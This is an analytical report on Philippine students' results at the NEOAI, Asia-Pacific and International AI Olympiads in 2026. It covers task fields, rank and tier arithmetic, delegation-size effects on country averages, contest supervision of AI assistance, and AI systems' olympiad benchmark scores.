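Before the contest, Central University announced that tasks "may include" machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. A month after the contest, Ateneo listed fields "including" machine learning, computer vision and audio processing in Asia Research News. Ateneo's list is better evidence because its delegation had done the tasks, while the organisers had only described what might come up. There was almost certainly an audio task, and a language task is also possible because "including" leaves room for other fields. *PH Secures 3rd Place Finish In Global AI Olympiad* lists the same three fields as Ateneo, but it drew on the Philippine organisers' statement, so it is not separate confirmation.

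An audio task would also have suited the Russian team trial, because IOAI's 2026 syllabus included audio models and part of the first round in Astana involved working with audio.

Image-recognition methods can also work on audio. A computer stores sound as a series of measurements, often 16,000 per second for speech, so a ten-second clip has 160,000 numbers. Programs commonly turn these into a spectrogram, a picture that shows time along one side, pitch along the other, and loudness as brightness. An image-recognition model can then learn to tell a cough from a dog's bark by their shapes in the picture. A student with a month of training in vision could reuse much of it, provided they knew to convert the sound into a spectrogram first.

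The number of tasks is less certain. The AI Alliance reported 12 problems and more than 30 hours of rounds, but these figures describe the Russian students' camp, and foreign entrants had only two contest days. The Alliance's figure of 140 hours of "continuous work" is just under six days, so it must be the length of the whole camp, including nights.

Ateneo ranked its students against the Russians, so both groups must have done some of the same tasks, most likely six. IOAI sets three tasks a day for two days, each worth up to 100 points, and Central University's selection rules gave Russian students up to 600 points for the on-site stage. The best Filipino score was 365.79 points, which would require at least four tasks on that scale. If this is right, about half of the camp's 12 problems counted for everyone and the rest were only for the Russians.

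At six hours a day, the common contest would have taken 12 hours, leaving at least 18 more hours of rounds for the Russians. The extra rounds probably gave them little advantage over the Filipinos. If the camp followed the announced dates of 2–8 May, most of those rounds came after the common contest.

Familiarity with the problem-setters may have mattered more. According to the AI Alliance, the Russian team's head coach and his staff wrote the camp's problems. Students who had trained with them before would have known what sort of problems they like to set. This advantage would have been smaller if any foreign coaches accepted IOAI's invitation to join the scientific committee.

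## Supervision, AI assistance and how AI systems do on such tasks

Only the 60 Russian students at SberUniversity competed in front of NEOAI's organisers. The foreign contestants, including all twelve Filipinos, competed online. By then, AI systems could write most of the code that such tasks need, and a file of predictions doesn't show whether a student or an AI agent trained the model that produced it.

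A Kaggle contest two months earlier, to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company, gives an idea of the AI help available. In a post for the chip maker NVIDIA, a data scientist described guiding AI agents through the work. The first-place entry used 150 models, selected from 850, in a stack, where some models learn to combine the predictions of others. Writing the code for that many experiments used to take a person far too long, but the agents largely removed that limit.

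### The rules at NEOAI

Central University describes NEOAI's participants as working "independently", which could exclude AI help or just mean that students did not compete in teams. Its contest page has no rule on AI assistants, internet use or remote supervision. Contestants may have received fuller rules after they registered, but the university does not appear to have published any.

The Russian students' coaches could set them an extra exam, and Central University's selection criteria allowed disqualification for copying at any stage. Those criteria governed places on the Russian team, so they are not evidence of how foreign entrants were checked.

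It is also unclear whether the twelve Filipinos worked at home or at a local venue and, if at a venue, who supervised them.

If the organisers allowed AI assistants, the scores partly reflect how well each student used them and which ones the student could afford. If they banned assistants without checking, a student who ignored the ban had an advantage over one who obeyed it. If they recorded screens or watched students by webcam, the scores are more trustworthy. There is no public evidence that anyone cheated.

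A few cases of undeclared help could still have changed the country ranking, which rested on three students per country. One student who gained 60 points from such help would have raised the country's average by 20. The scoring scale could also have lowered honest contestants' scores. Suppose that NEOAI used IOAI's 2025 formula and that, on one task, the baseline scored 60% and the best honest model 80%. An honest student at 75% would earn 75 points, but only 50 if an entrant with AI help reached 90%. Every honest contestant's points on the task would fall by the same third, so their order would not change, but the task would count for less in their totals.

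None of this favours the Philippines, because all students outside Russia, including the Romanians, competed online. The best check on the Filipino students' ability came eight weeks later at APOAI, where a closely supervised team of eight, including seven from the NEOAI delegation, won four medals. The NEOAI result is therefore unlikely to have been mainly the work of AI assistants, though the APOAI medals don't confirm any individual score from May.

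### What other contests do

Several contests with students in many places have published more about their safeguards than NEOAI.

| Contest | Where students work | AI assistants | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEOAI 2026, foreign entrants | Home or a local venue | No published rule | None published |
| APOAI 2026 | Official national sites | No rule in Ateneo's account | Invigilators, live video, one shared cloud system |
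| IOAI 2025 | One hall in Beijing | One small model, with a length limit | Live screen monitoring and recording |
| NOI.PH 2026, online round | Home | Ban on generative AI | Scratch work and video interviews |
| IATI 2026 | Designated local sites | Not covered here | Screen recording |

APOAI is the closest comparison, since it belongs to the same system and its contestants were also spread across countries. Asia Research News describes a six-hour session without breaks at Ateneo, with independent invigilators in the room. The Chinese organising committee coordinated live Zoom streams from all the official sites, so someone without a stake in the national result could watch each room. This matters because Ateneo BUILD both trained the Philippine team and hosted its exam, and hosts in other countries may have been in the same position. The shared cloud system gave all contestants equal computing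 power, and the organisers released the standings only after auditing the scores.

The older informatics contests use similar arrangements. IATI (2026), an international informatics tournament held online, required contestants to work at designated local sites and built screen recording into its contest system. NOI.PH, the Philippine informatics olympiad, prepares a single venue for the Asia-Pacific informatics olympiad, and Filipino students may compete only there.

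Supervision is harder in NOI.PH's own first round, which lasts nine to ten days and which students fit into their free time. Nobody can watch them for that long, so contestants must submit all their notes and scratch paper, and a panel may interview potential semi-finalists by video about how their solutions work. A student who copied a program from a chatbot may struggle to explain why it is correct. Students may consult anything published before the round began, but they may not use generative AI, even to interpret a problem. For 2026, NOI.PH added safeguards to preserve "the competitive integrity of the contest" and introduced a supervised on-site semi-final, so a student who cheats online now gains little more than a place in that round.

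The Open Olympiad, a Russian programming contest, also publishes such rules. Its *Qualification contest rules*, which cover the online qualifier, list the use of AI and language models among the grounds for disqualification. A short notice like this on NEOAI's page would have shown what the organisers permitted, though not whether contestants complied.

### A limited assistant for everyone

The 2025 IOAI in Beijing, by contrast, let every contestant use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, through the contest platform. Each query could contain at most 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. The rules prohibited all other chatbots and coding assistants.

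A model of this size could explain an error message or write a routine function, but it was little help with an unfamiliar research problem. The limit also put students on an equal footing, since those who subscribed to a better model at home could not use it in the hall. IOAI could enforce the limit because contestants worked on the organisers' laptops, without phones, while staff watched and recorded their screens.

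IOAI's *Contest Rules* for 2026 cover the same three contests as in 2025: the individual contest, a team challenge and a simplified individual contest for newer participating countries. The allowance for GPT-4o-mini may have changed by 2026. The model was already old in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 IOAI was ready to test much stronger models separately.

### The AI Models Track

Companies and university laboratories could enter AI systems in IOAI 2026 through a separate track. IOAI's *AI Model Track* lists the registration period as 1 June to 27 July, but the track's rules end it on 15 July, so the organisers probably extended it. Each organisation could enter up to three models, one of which could be an internal model not available to the public. The first model was free and each additional one cost €25,000, but IOAI's sponsors could enter two for free.

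Under the plan, entrants would receive the same three tasks through Kaggle when each student round began, on 4 and 6 August. Their systems then had six hours to write and submit solutions. A person could start a system with a short prompt supplied by IOAI and enter a second standard prompt if it stopped. People could also restart a failed service, but could not correct or debug anything. The system had to submit its own entries and write a short report on each problem.

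The AI systems worked under different conditions from the students. IOAI scored each submission on standard Kaggle hardware with one graphics processor, but the AI system ran on its owner's machines, with no limit on their size. Entrants had to declare whether they had used the internet, several agents at once or private tools. A laboratory could have had dozens of agents trying ideas in parallel, while a student in the hall worked alone. The track tests what a well-funded organisation can achieve in six hours, which may be far more than a contestant at home could get from an ordinary subscription.

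The scoring also makes it harder to compare AI systems with the students. On each task, a system's score is measured against the best AI score, and entries are then ranked by percentile. Gold, silver and bronze go to the best AI entries, so a gold in this track would not show that a system had beaten the student gold medallists. The jury would give awards only to publicly available models whose results it could reproduce. It planned to publish percentiles but not the underlying scores, and IOAI reserved any comparison with humans for itself, "in bounded form".

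After the second day, each organisation had 48 hours to choose between appearing under its own name and using a pseudonym. It could not withdraw, and a pseudonymous entry could not win a medal. Weak results therefore stay on the leaderboard, but a well-known company can hide its name if it does badly. As a result, the named entries will tend to look better than the field as a whole, and readers may not be able to tell which famous models did badly.

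IOAI planned to announce results for AI systems about six weeks after the contest, but does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. AlphaGalileo, a research news service, reported that human contestants at Astana won 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals. These counts fit the 2025 rules, which gave gold to about the top twelfth of contestants, silver or better to the top quarter and a medal to the top half. An AI system would have needed to match roughly the 37th-best student for a gold-level score, and it is unknown whether any did.

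Outsiders should eventually be able to test AI systems on the tasks, because IOAI promised to release the tasks and data within six weeks of the contest. Such a test would be weaker evidence than the track, since newer models may have been trained on the published solutions.

### Full marks at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) has much better data. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark from a company that tests AI models, covers 18 problems from three years of the contest. On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both stood at 100%. Three other results put these scores in context:

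| Model | Score | Cost per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | $5.31 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | $6.50 | 32 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | $1.26 | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% | $4.35 | 17 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.56% | $0.20 | 36 minutes |

The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the companies trained them before the 2026 problems came out. They also had no internet access. They could compile and test their programs but received no official score until the end, whereas human contestants see a result after each submission.

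AI systems improved quickly. In August 2025, an OpenAI system entered the olympiad's online AI track under the human time and submission limits and finished behind only five of 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) lists AI scores of 74.4% and 88.9% on that year's problems. *LiveOIBench*, which tested 34 models on recent informatics olympiads, found that GPT-5 outperformed most contestants but not the top medallists. Fifteen months after the OpenAI result, two models had reached full marks. Progress in mathematics was similar. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported scoring 100% on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the AFP report *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) in Digital Journal.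 By October, specially trained versions of NVIDIA's own models had reached gold level in both subjects, according to the company's *One Model Family, Two Gold-Level Results* (2026).

The way people run a model can matter as much as the model. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three IOI tasks, with one attempt at each answer and no testing or revision. Averaged over nine prompt styles, the model scored 67.04 out of 100 on one task and 24.88 on another, while the average human contestant scored 37 to 38 on all three. A student who pastes a problem into a chatbot may get similarly uneven help. An agent that can run code and fix its own mistakes is a much greater threat to an unsupervised contest.

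### Why training a model is a different test

An AI system that earns full marks at IOI will not necessarily do as well on NEOAI's tasks. In informatics, an agent can check its own work by writing a slow program that is clearly correct, generating thousands of small examples, and comparing the slow program's answers with those of its fast one. Each round takes seconds and usually shows where the mistake is.

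A model-training task offers no such certainty, since a ten-minute experiment may raise the score only through luck. An agent types faster than a student, but it still has to wait for the graphics processor. If each of the 850 models in the Kaggle example took two minutes to train, training them all on one processor would take 28 hours, more than twice the 12 hours of a two-day IOAI contest. Under those limits, choosing a few good experiments matters more than writing code quickly, so a student with good judgement could keep an advantage over an agent for longer than in informatics.

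That is an argument about the tasks, though, not a measured result. The agents that solve informatics problems can also inspect data and learn from failed experiments, and the Kaggle win shows that they already help with competitive machine learning. It would be surprising if the best systems of 2026 did badly on IOAI's tasks.

### What the contest still measures

Letting students use the best AI tools in contests like NEOAI would partly reward whoever could pay for the most computing, and the results would reveal less about the students as agents need less guidance. One argument for allowing the tools is that contests are becoming less useful without them. Universities and employers value a medal because it predicts useful work, and on this argument, the ability to build a model unaided predicts less if a few dollars of computing produces the same model. The NVIDIA example supports allowing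 the tools up to a point, since a person still guided the agents.

The other view is that an olympiad measures people, so AI scores don't matter as long as contestants work without AI. Schools still teach arithmetic although calculators are better at it, partly because people who can't do the work themselves have trouble noticing when the tool is wrong. IOAI takes roughly this position, and its rules for the AI track keep the students' ranking separate and describe the machine results as material for learning.

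There is little evidence yet on whether practising with AI strengthens or weakens what students can do alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined how changes in practice style in the AI era relate to results in contests without AI. Its IOI data covered 345 results from 243 contestants between 2023 and 2025. The estimated difference was 18.1 points with a standard error of 18.0, so the true difference could easily be zero.

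The second view is more convincing for a supervised contest. A student who chose sensible experiments and diagnosed a failing model at APOAI showed real understanding, whatever an AI system would have scored. The view applies less well to NEOAI's remote rounds, because it assumes that the organisers prevented contestants from using AI. Until Central University publishes its rules, a NEOAI score is good evidence of what a student submitted but weaker evidence of what the student could do alone.

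## How the scores, award tiers and country ranking were worked out

Central University does not appear to have published NEOAI's 2026 leaderboard, so Ateneo's announcement is the only source for the Filipino students' results. Asia Research News gives exact overall ranks for three of the twelve students and a score for one.

| School | Overall rank | Tier, according to Ateneo |
|---|---|---|
| Brent International School Manila | 17th, with 365.79 points | Equivalent gold |
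| De La Salle University–Dasmariñas High School | 51st | Equivalent silver |
| Philippine Science High School, Calabarzon | 56th | Equivalent silver |
| Philippine Science High School (Calabarzon, Main and Central Luzon, one each); Grace Christian College; St. Scholastica's Academy of Marikina | Between 57th and 100th | Equivalent bronze |
| Philippine Science High School, Main Campus | Below 100th; 110th on Day 2 | Equivalent honourable mention |
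| Stanford Online High School; University of Mindanao Ilang High School; Philippine Science High School, Calabarzon | Below 100th | Certificate only |

The range for the five bronze-tier students follows from Ateneo's count of eight Filipinos in the top 100. All sixteen contestants who finished above the Brent student were Russian or Romanian.

Ateneo reported that one student ranked 110th on the second day alone, but *PH Secures 3rd Place Finish In Global AI Olympiad* describes the student as "placing 110th worldwide". The student's overall rank is unpublished.

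### What 365.79 points was out of

Neither Ateneo nor Central University states the maximum score. *Awesome IOAI Tasks*, a public collection of olympiad problems, doesn't include the 2026 tasks, so outsiders can't use it to work out the maximum. The maximum was probably 600, in which case the top-scoring Filipino earned 61% of it. If there were eight tasks, as in 2025, each worth 100 points, the maximum would be 800 and the top-scoring Filipino would have earned 46%.

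Even a reliable percentage would be hard to interpret. The winner of IOAI 2025 scored 542.05 points over six tasks, or 90%, according to Do It in Poland's *Polish Students Dominate International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*. In that year's Swedish final, which had five tasks worth 100 points each, the top two students scored 422.55 and 310.64, according to Kattis' *AI-olympiadens Final 2025* (2025). The Swedish runner-up earned 62% of the points, almost the same share as the 17th-placed student at NEOAI may have earned. The two students can't be judged equally good on that basis, because the tasks, baselines and rivals were all different. For NEOAI, the rank is more informative than the score, provided the size of the field is known.

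### How many contestants there were

Ateneo wrote that the Philippine team "competed against 224 young computer scientists", and Newsbytes.PH repeated the figure. Taken literally, this means 236 people competed, including the twelve Filipinos.

The figure of 224 was probably the whole field. It equals the 60 Russians on site plus the 164 candidates in the preliminary rounds, both reported in AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad* (2026). If so, the Filipinos would be among the 164 and would have faced 212 others, not 224. This is inferred from the sum, since neither Central University nor the Alliance has published a breakdown.

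The main doubt is who the 164 were. "Preliminary rounds" could include the online qualifier for Russian students, in which case the sum counts some of the 60 twice. But in August the AI Alliance described the same 164 as taking part in the "remote stages", directly after noting that students from other countries could compete online, which better fits foreign entrants in the main contest. Ateneo's figure may not be independent confirmation, because its announcement came three weeks after the Alliance's first report and someone may have just added the two numbers.

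It is unclear how many of the 164 entrants seriously attempted the contest, which IOAI had recommended as practice. If 40 of them gave up after looking at the first task, a student ranked 100th was effectively 100th out of 124.

### Tiers without medals

IOAI's 2025 rules set the cut-offs for gold, silver and bronze at roughly the top twelfth, quarter and half of contestants, as science olympiads usually do. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for example, Turkmenistan's best contestant came 56th out of about 670, just outside the top twelfth, and won silver, according to IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). The country's next three contestants finished ahead of 58% to 69% of the field and won bronze.

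Applying the same fractions to NEOAI gives different cut-offs for different field sizes:

| Assumed field | Last gold | Last silver | Last bronze | Do the reported tiers fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 (remote entrants only) | 13th | 41st | 82nd | No: 17th would be silver |
| 224 (Russians and remote entrants) | 18th | 56th | 112th | Yes |
| 236 (224 opponents and twelve Filipinos) | 19th | 59th | 118th | Yes |

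With 224 contestants, the student in 56th place took the last silver. If the cut-offs are rounded down, a field of 223 would have put that student in the bronze tier. The fit is good evidence that someone applied the usual fractions to a field of at least about 224, but it doesn't rule out 236. It is weaker evidence of the real number of contestants, because Ateneo may have worked out the tiers from the total it published.

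Ateneo attached the word "equivalent" to every tier, most likely because NEOAI gave the Filipinos no medals. The announcement mentions only certificates from Central University and the AI Alliance. Central University does not mention medals on its contest page, and in May the AI Alliance reported only special prizes, such as "To the Very End" for the will to win. An "equivalent gold" therefore probably means a rank that would have earned gold at an olympiad with the usual cut-offs. Ateneo did not say who assigned the tiers.

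Regional contests don't have to use those cut-offs. At the 2026 Asia-Pacific Linguistics Olympiad, 62 of the 80 official participants won medals and the other 18 received honourable mentions (APLO, 2026). Under similarly generous rules, several more Filipinos would probably have reached a medal tier at NEOAI.

The basis for the honourable mention is less clear. The IMO gives one to a contestant who wins no medal but solves at least one problem perfectly, but that rule doesn't suit tasks without perfect solutions. Ateneo linked the award to the student's Day 2 result. A rank of 110th is just inside the top half of the 224 contestants, so the student may have earned the mention by reaching the bronze standard on one of the two days.

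All twelve students received certificates, which Ateneo presented as a "100% certification rate". No pass mark has been published, so the rate shows only that all twelve completed the contest.

### The top-three average

Ateneo ranked the countries by this average:

country score = (best + second-best + third-best) / 3

The Philippines' score was the average of the points earned by its students in 17th, 51st and 56th place. The 17th-place student scored 365.79. If the other two had scored 260 and 250 (invented figures), the country's score would have been (365.79 + 260 + 250) / 3 = 291.93. No country's actual average has been published.

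There is no sign of an official country table. Central University says that "participation is individual", and neither of the AI Alliance's reports ranks countries at NEOAI. Someone at IOAI PH could have calculated the order from a leaderboard that showed each contestant's country, or the organisers could have sent a table to the official representatives of registered countries. Ateneo's wording is consistent with either. For APOAI, by contrast, Asia Research News said the contest's scientific committee released the standings.

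Unofficial country rankings are common in this field. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026), for example, calls the world contest's medal standings "unofficial". An unofficial calculation can be correct, but others need the scores to check it.

They would also need to know which countries were eligible. A country with one or two entrants has no top-three average, and Ateneo did not explain whether the ranking left such countries out. Ateneo also distinguished "national delegations" from "independent competitors", so three strong students who registered separately may not have counted as a team. The ranking therefore included delegations from at most 17 foreign countries, and possibly far fewer.

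The individual ranks make third place plausible. Since no one from a fourth country finished above 17th, a rival could overtake the Philippines only with three consistently good results. If scores across the field were roughly normally distributed, three students who all placed near 38th would have matched the Filipino average.

### The effect of delegation size

A larger delegation has more chances to produce three high scores. Suppose students in two countries are equally able and their scores follow a bell curve. The standard deviation measures the typical distance of a score from the mean. The best three of twelve entrants are expected to score 1.63, 1.12 and 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, an average of 1.18. The best three of four are expected to score 1.03 and 0.30 above the mean and 0.30 below it, an average of 0.34.

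The same effect appears in ranks. If a country's entrants were a random sample of NEOAI's 224 contestants, its best three would on average finish in these places:

| Entrants | Top-three average, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected places of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 45th, 90th, 135th |
| 6 | 0.70 | 32nd, 64th, 96th |
| 8 | 0.92 | 25th, 50th, 75th |
| 12 | 1.18 | 17th, 35th, 52nd |
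| 60 | 1.99 | 4th, 7th, 11th |

A delegation of twelve has an advantage of 0.84 standard deviations over a delegation of four. To make up for it, the average student in the smaller delegation would have to be better than about 80% of the students in the larger one.

The Filipinos placed 17th, 51st and 56th, so their top three did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the best three of twelve random contestants. Twelve students of average standard for this contest would therefore have been enough to produce the Philippines' top-three average. That standard still required some skill, because more than a quarter of the field were Russians who had already passed a national qualifier.

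How much the size of the delegation helped depends on how many students the other countries entered. If the 17 countries include the Philippines but not Russia, the other 16 entered 152 students, an average of nine or ten each. A delegation of twelve has an advantage of only about 0.1 standard deviations over a delegation of ten. But the delegations probably varied more in size, and Romania may have sent a large group and several countries only a handful.

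The calculation also assumes that small delegations are random samples, but a country with four places tries to send its four best students. If it always chose correctly, leaving the others at home would not lower its score. IOAI PH's later choice gives an idea of how far selection falls short of that. Of the four students it sent to the world contest, whom Asia Research News lists with their schools, one had finished NEOAI in 17th place, one in 56th and two outside the top 100. If only those four had entered NEOAI, the third score in the average would have come from outside the top 100 instead of from 56th place. Three students placed near 54th, rather than 38th, could then have matched the Philippines. It is unknown whether any country had three such students, so the Philippines might or might not have kept third place with a team of four.

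The Brent student beat every entrant from outside Russia and Romania. If Romania had 20 entrants, that group contained 144 students, twelve of them Filipino. Had they all been equally able, a Filipino would have come first about one time in twelve. This suggests that the best Filipino student was stronger than the delegation's size would predict, although it is a single result from a remote contest.

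### Other ways to rank countries

The top-three average suits an open contest because a country can enter beginners without lowering its score. An average over all entrants would have lowered the Philippines' score for entering nine more students. Counting three scores also keeps one outstanding student from determining a country's rank alone, and three is few enough for a country with a normal four-member olympiad team to take part.

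Medal counts are more familiar but depend even more on team size. Twelve average contestants can expect six medals in total, and four can expect two. In an unofficial medal table for IOAI 2025, Japan and Hong Kong tied for eighth place with one gold, one silver and two bronzes each, although Japan had four contestants and Hong Kong had eight.

Under the award tiers, the Philippines had one gold, two silvers and five bronzes at NEOAI. Twelve average contestants would be expected to get one gold, two silvers and three bronzes, so the Filipinos outperformed the field in the middle of the ranking rather than at the top. Eight of them reached the top 100, compared with the five or six expected from a random twelve. A random group would do that well about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that the team had above-average depth.

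Medal counts also lose information, because a student who just reaches the gold standard counts the same as the winner. At the linguistics contest, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan each won one gold, three silvers and four bronzes, but APLO ranked them first, second and third on average scores of 66.5, 61.6 and 58.1. The choice of measure can also reverse the order of two countries. The Hellenic Mathematical Society's *BMO2026 Final Results* (2026) lists Türkiye first among countries at the 2026 Balkan Mathematical Olympiad, with 168 points and two golds, ahead of Uzbekistan, with 159 points and five golds. Uzbekistan would have won on golds, and might have won on a top-three average too, since its best three contestants all took gold and Türkiye's third did not.

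Both of those contests avoid the size problem in their main comparisons by giving the countries equal teams, with eight official participants each in linguistics and six each for the leading Balkan countries. NEOAI could avoid it too if each country named four scoring members before the contest and entered everyone else as individuals.

When delegations differ in size, countries can also be ranked by their median, the score of each delegation's middle student. Adding more students of the same standard doesn't tend to raise it. The Philippines' sixth and seventh students, the middle two of its delegation, both finished between 57th and 100th, so its typical member was in the top half of the field. But a country could improve its position in a median ranking by leaving its less experienced students at home, and an open practice contest is most useful to those students.

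## How the same students did in two later contests

NEOAI was the first of three international contests that Filipino students entered in 2026. Eight took part in the Asia-Pacific olympiad (APOAI) at the end of June, and four went to the world contest, IOAI, in August. All but one of these students had been at NEOAI in May, so their later results are a useful check on the ranks there.

### Sixth place at the Asia-Pacific olympiad

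APOAI drew 129 students from 18 countries, according to *Filipino students win 4 medals in Asia-Pacific AI Olympiad* (2026). They sat a six-hour exam on machine learning, mathematical modelling and algorithmic problem-solving. The Filipinos won one gold medal, one silver and two bronzes, and finished 8th, 23rd, 42nd, 52nd, 88th, 95th, 101st and 114th.

Those eight places average 65.4, close to the middle place of 65th in a field of 129. The medal count was also about average if APOAI gave medals to about half the field, as IOAI does, because eight typical contestants would then be expected to win four. The delegation as a whole therefore did about as well as the rest of the field, though one member did much better.

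The country ranking is harder to assess. IOAI PH reported that the Philippines tied for sixth place with several other countries, according to The Manila Times (2026). Average scores with decimals would rarely produce such a tie, so the organisers probably counted medals. Saudi Arabia won one gold and three silvers, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi AI Team Wins Six Awards at Asia-Pacific Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*. It matched the Philippines in golds and in total medals, but a table that also counted silvers would put it ahead. The Philippines' sixth place may therefore depend on a ranking that treats silver and bronze alike.

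The organisers do not appear to have published a full table. The Saudi report confirms the number of students and countries, but not the Philippine results. The date is also slightly uncertain. AKIpress' *Students from Kyrgyzstan win silver and bronze medals at Asia-Pacific Olympiad* (2026) puts the contest on 13 June, the first day of the period IOAI had announced, but Ateneo's date of 27 June is more credible. Asia Research News gives the weekday and hours of the exam, and live video linked all the official sites, so different countries could not have held it on separate dates.

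Ateneo and the AI Alliance date the first APOAI to 2026, although a task collection has an entry for 2025. Al Riyadh Daily also called the 2026 contest "inaugural", which supports the later date.

### Four medals in Astana

IOAI had planned its 2026 contest for Abu Dhabi but announced on 21 March that it was moving the contest to Astana, citing contestants' safety after "recent developments in the Middle East" (IOAI, 2026). The individual contest ran on the mornings and early afternoons of 4 and 6 August, according to the schedule in IOAI's *Republic of Kazakhstan*. Besides the audio, image-attack and text-detection tasks, students had to control robots in a virtual environment, search for words by meaning and generate versions of the olympiad's logo. IOAI's *What happens when autonomous AI takes on the same tasks* reports that fifteen AI systems attempted the same six tasks in a separate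 track.

All four Filipinos won medals. One took silver in 80th place, and the other three took bronze. Asia Research News does not give the bronze medallists' ranks, but the contest awarded 37 golds, 73 silvers and 110 bronzes, so they must have finished between about 111th and 220th.

The size of the field depends on who was counting:

| Source | Contestants | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
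| Ateneo | 466 | 108 |
| AI Alliance | 465 opponents | 105 |
| TÜBİTAK, Türkiye's state research council | 473 | 108 |
| Singapore's Ministry of Education | 440 | 95 |
| JetBrains, which coordinates the Cypriot team | 440 | 95 |

The higher Turkish figure comes from TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lower one appears in the Singapore Ministry of Education's *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals* (2026) and JetBrains' *Cyprus IOAI Team Training*. The difference is most likely due to GAITE, IOAI's contest for countries new to science olympiads, which IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026) defines as the ordinary competition with hints. The medal counts fit this explanation, since the 220 medals are exactly half of 440 and the 110 golds and silvers are exactly a quarter. The highest-ranked Filipino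 was therefore probably 80th out of 440, in the top 18% rather than the top 17% that Ateneo reported.

Relative to that field, the team did better than at either earlier contest. Four contestants picked at random would win two medals on average, and all four would win medals only about one time in sixteen. Their expected places, from best to worst, would be 88th, 176th, 265th and 353rd. The best Filipino finished close to 88th, but the weakest finished no lower than about 220th.

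Among newcomers, the Philippine team stood out more for having no weak result than for its silver. By Ateneo's count, 11 of the 18 debuting countries, including the Philippines, won at least one silver. Belarus, which also debuted with four students, won one silver and one bronze, according to its Ministry of Education's *Flawless debut* (2026).

### Thirteen students, three contests

Each row below is one student. The NEOAI results come from Newsbytes.PH and the other two columns from Ateneo's announcements.

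| School | NEOAI, about 224 contestants | APOAI, 129 contestants | IOAI, about 440 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent International School Manila | 17th | Absent | Bronze |
| De La Salle University–Dasmariñas High School | 51st | 42nd, bronze | Absent |
| Philippine Science High School, Calabarzon | 56th | Absent | 80th, silver |
| Philippine Science High School, Calabarzon | 57th–100th | 88th, honourable mention | Absent |
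| Philippine Science High School, Main Campus | 57th–100th | 23rd, silver | Absent |
| St. Scholastica's Academy of Marikina | 57th–100th | 114th | Absent |
| Philippine Science High School, Central Luzon | 57th–100th | Absent | Absent |
| Grace Christian College | 57th–100th | Absent | Absent |
| Philippine Science High School, Calabarzon | Below 100th | 8th, gold | Absent |
| University of Mindanao Ilang High School | Below 100th | 52nd, bronze | Bronze |
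| Philippine Science High School, Main Campus | Below 100th | 101st | Bronze |
| Stanford Online High School | Below 100th | Absent | Absent |
| Philippine Science High School, Central Luzon | Absent | 95th, honourable mention | Absent |

Seven students sat both contests, and in this small group a good rank at NEOAI in May did not predict a good rank at APOAI in June. The four who had been in NEOAI's top 100 finished 67th on average at APOAI, while the other three averaged 54th. The largest change was by a Calabarzon student, who received only a certificate at NEOAI and came 8th at APOAI eight weeks later.

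The order of the Philippines' two best-known results also reversed in Astana. The Brent student, 17th at NEOAI, won bronze, while the Calabarzon student, 56th at NEOAI, won silver. The Calabarzon student moved up slightly relative to the field, from the top 25% (56th of 224) to the top 18% (80th of 440). The Brent student dropped from the top 8% to somewhere in the second quarter of the field.

Only two students competed in all three contests. One of them, from the Main Campus, finished outside the top 100 at NEOAI and in the bottom quarter at APOAI, but then beat at least half the field at the world contest.

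### How the four were chosen

Ateneo has said only that a "merit-based national screening process" selected the team. It has not published the scores or explained how much each round counted.

The screening for the world contest was probably based on IOAI PH's own rounds, possibly combined with who was free to travel. It did not follow the APOAI ranking, since the three best Filipinos there, in 8th, 23rd and 42nd place, all missed the world contest, while the student in 101st place went. It did not follow the NEOAI ranking either, since the students in 17th and 56th place went but the one in 51st did not.

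APOAI counted for so little because of its timing. IOAI requires countries to finish selection before the at-home round, which in 2026 began on 1 July, four days after APOAI. A country that waited for the APOAI results would have had almost no time to use them in its selection.

The four medals suggest that the selection was sound, but they do not show that it picked the best four students, because nobody knows how the APOAI gold medallist would have done in Astana.

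### What can move a student so far

Luck has a large effect when a contest has few tasks. A student who has a good first idea may gain 40 points, and one who spends two hours on a bug may lose as many. Suppose that students' underlying ability, measured in points per task, has a standard deviation of 20, and that a student's score on any single task varies around that level with a standard deviation of 25. These figures are invented, but they give an idea of the size of the effect. Averaging over several tasks reduces the variation:

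- over six tasks, it falls to 25 / √6 ≈ 10 points;
- over three tasks, it falls only to 25 / √3 ≈ 14 points.

Under these assumptions, an exactly average student in a six-task contest with 224 entrants would finish between about 73rd and 151st two times out of three, which is anywhere from well inside NEOAI's bronze tier to well outside it. If APOAI, with 129 entrants, had three tasks, as its six-hour length suggests, the range would be 36th to 93rd.

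Luck could easily explain the Brent student's change. A student who came 17th of 224 would miss the top quarter in a second, equally strong contest a little over one time in five. The best of twelve results usually involves some good luck, which tends not to repeat. The rise to 8th place is harder to explain by luck. In this example, a student of any ability would have less than a 1% chance of finishing outside NEOAI's top 100 and then in APOAI's top eight, so something besides luck probably contributed.

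The contests' different topics may have affected the students' results. NEOAI covered computer vision and audio, whereas Ateneo's description of APOAI mentions mathematical modelling and algorithms. A student with a background in mathematics or programming contests would have found APOAI, held in June, more familiar. The tasks in Astana differed from both and included robots and text detection.

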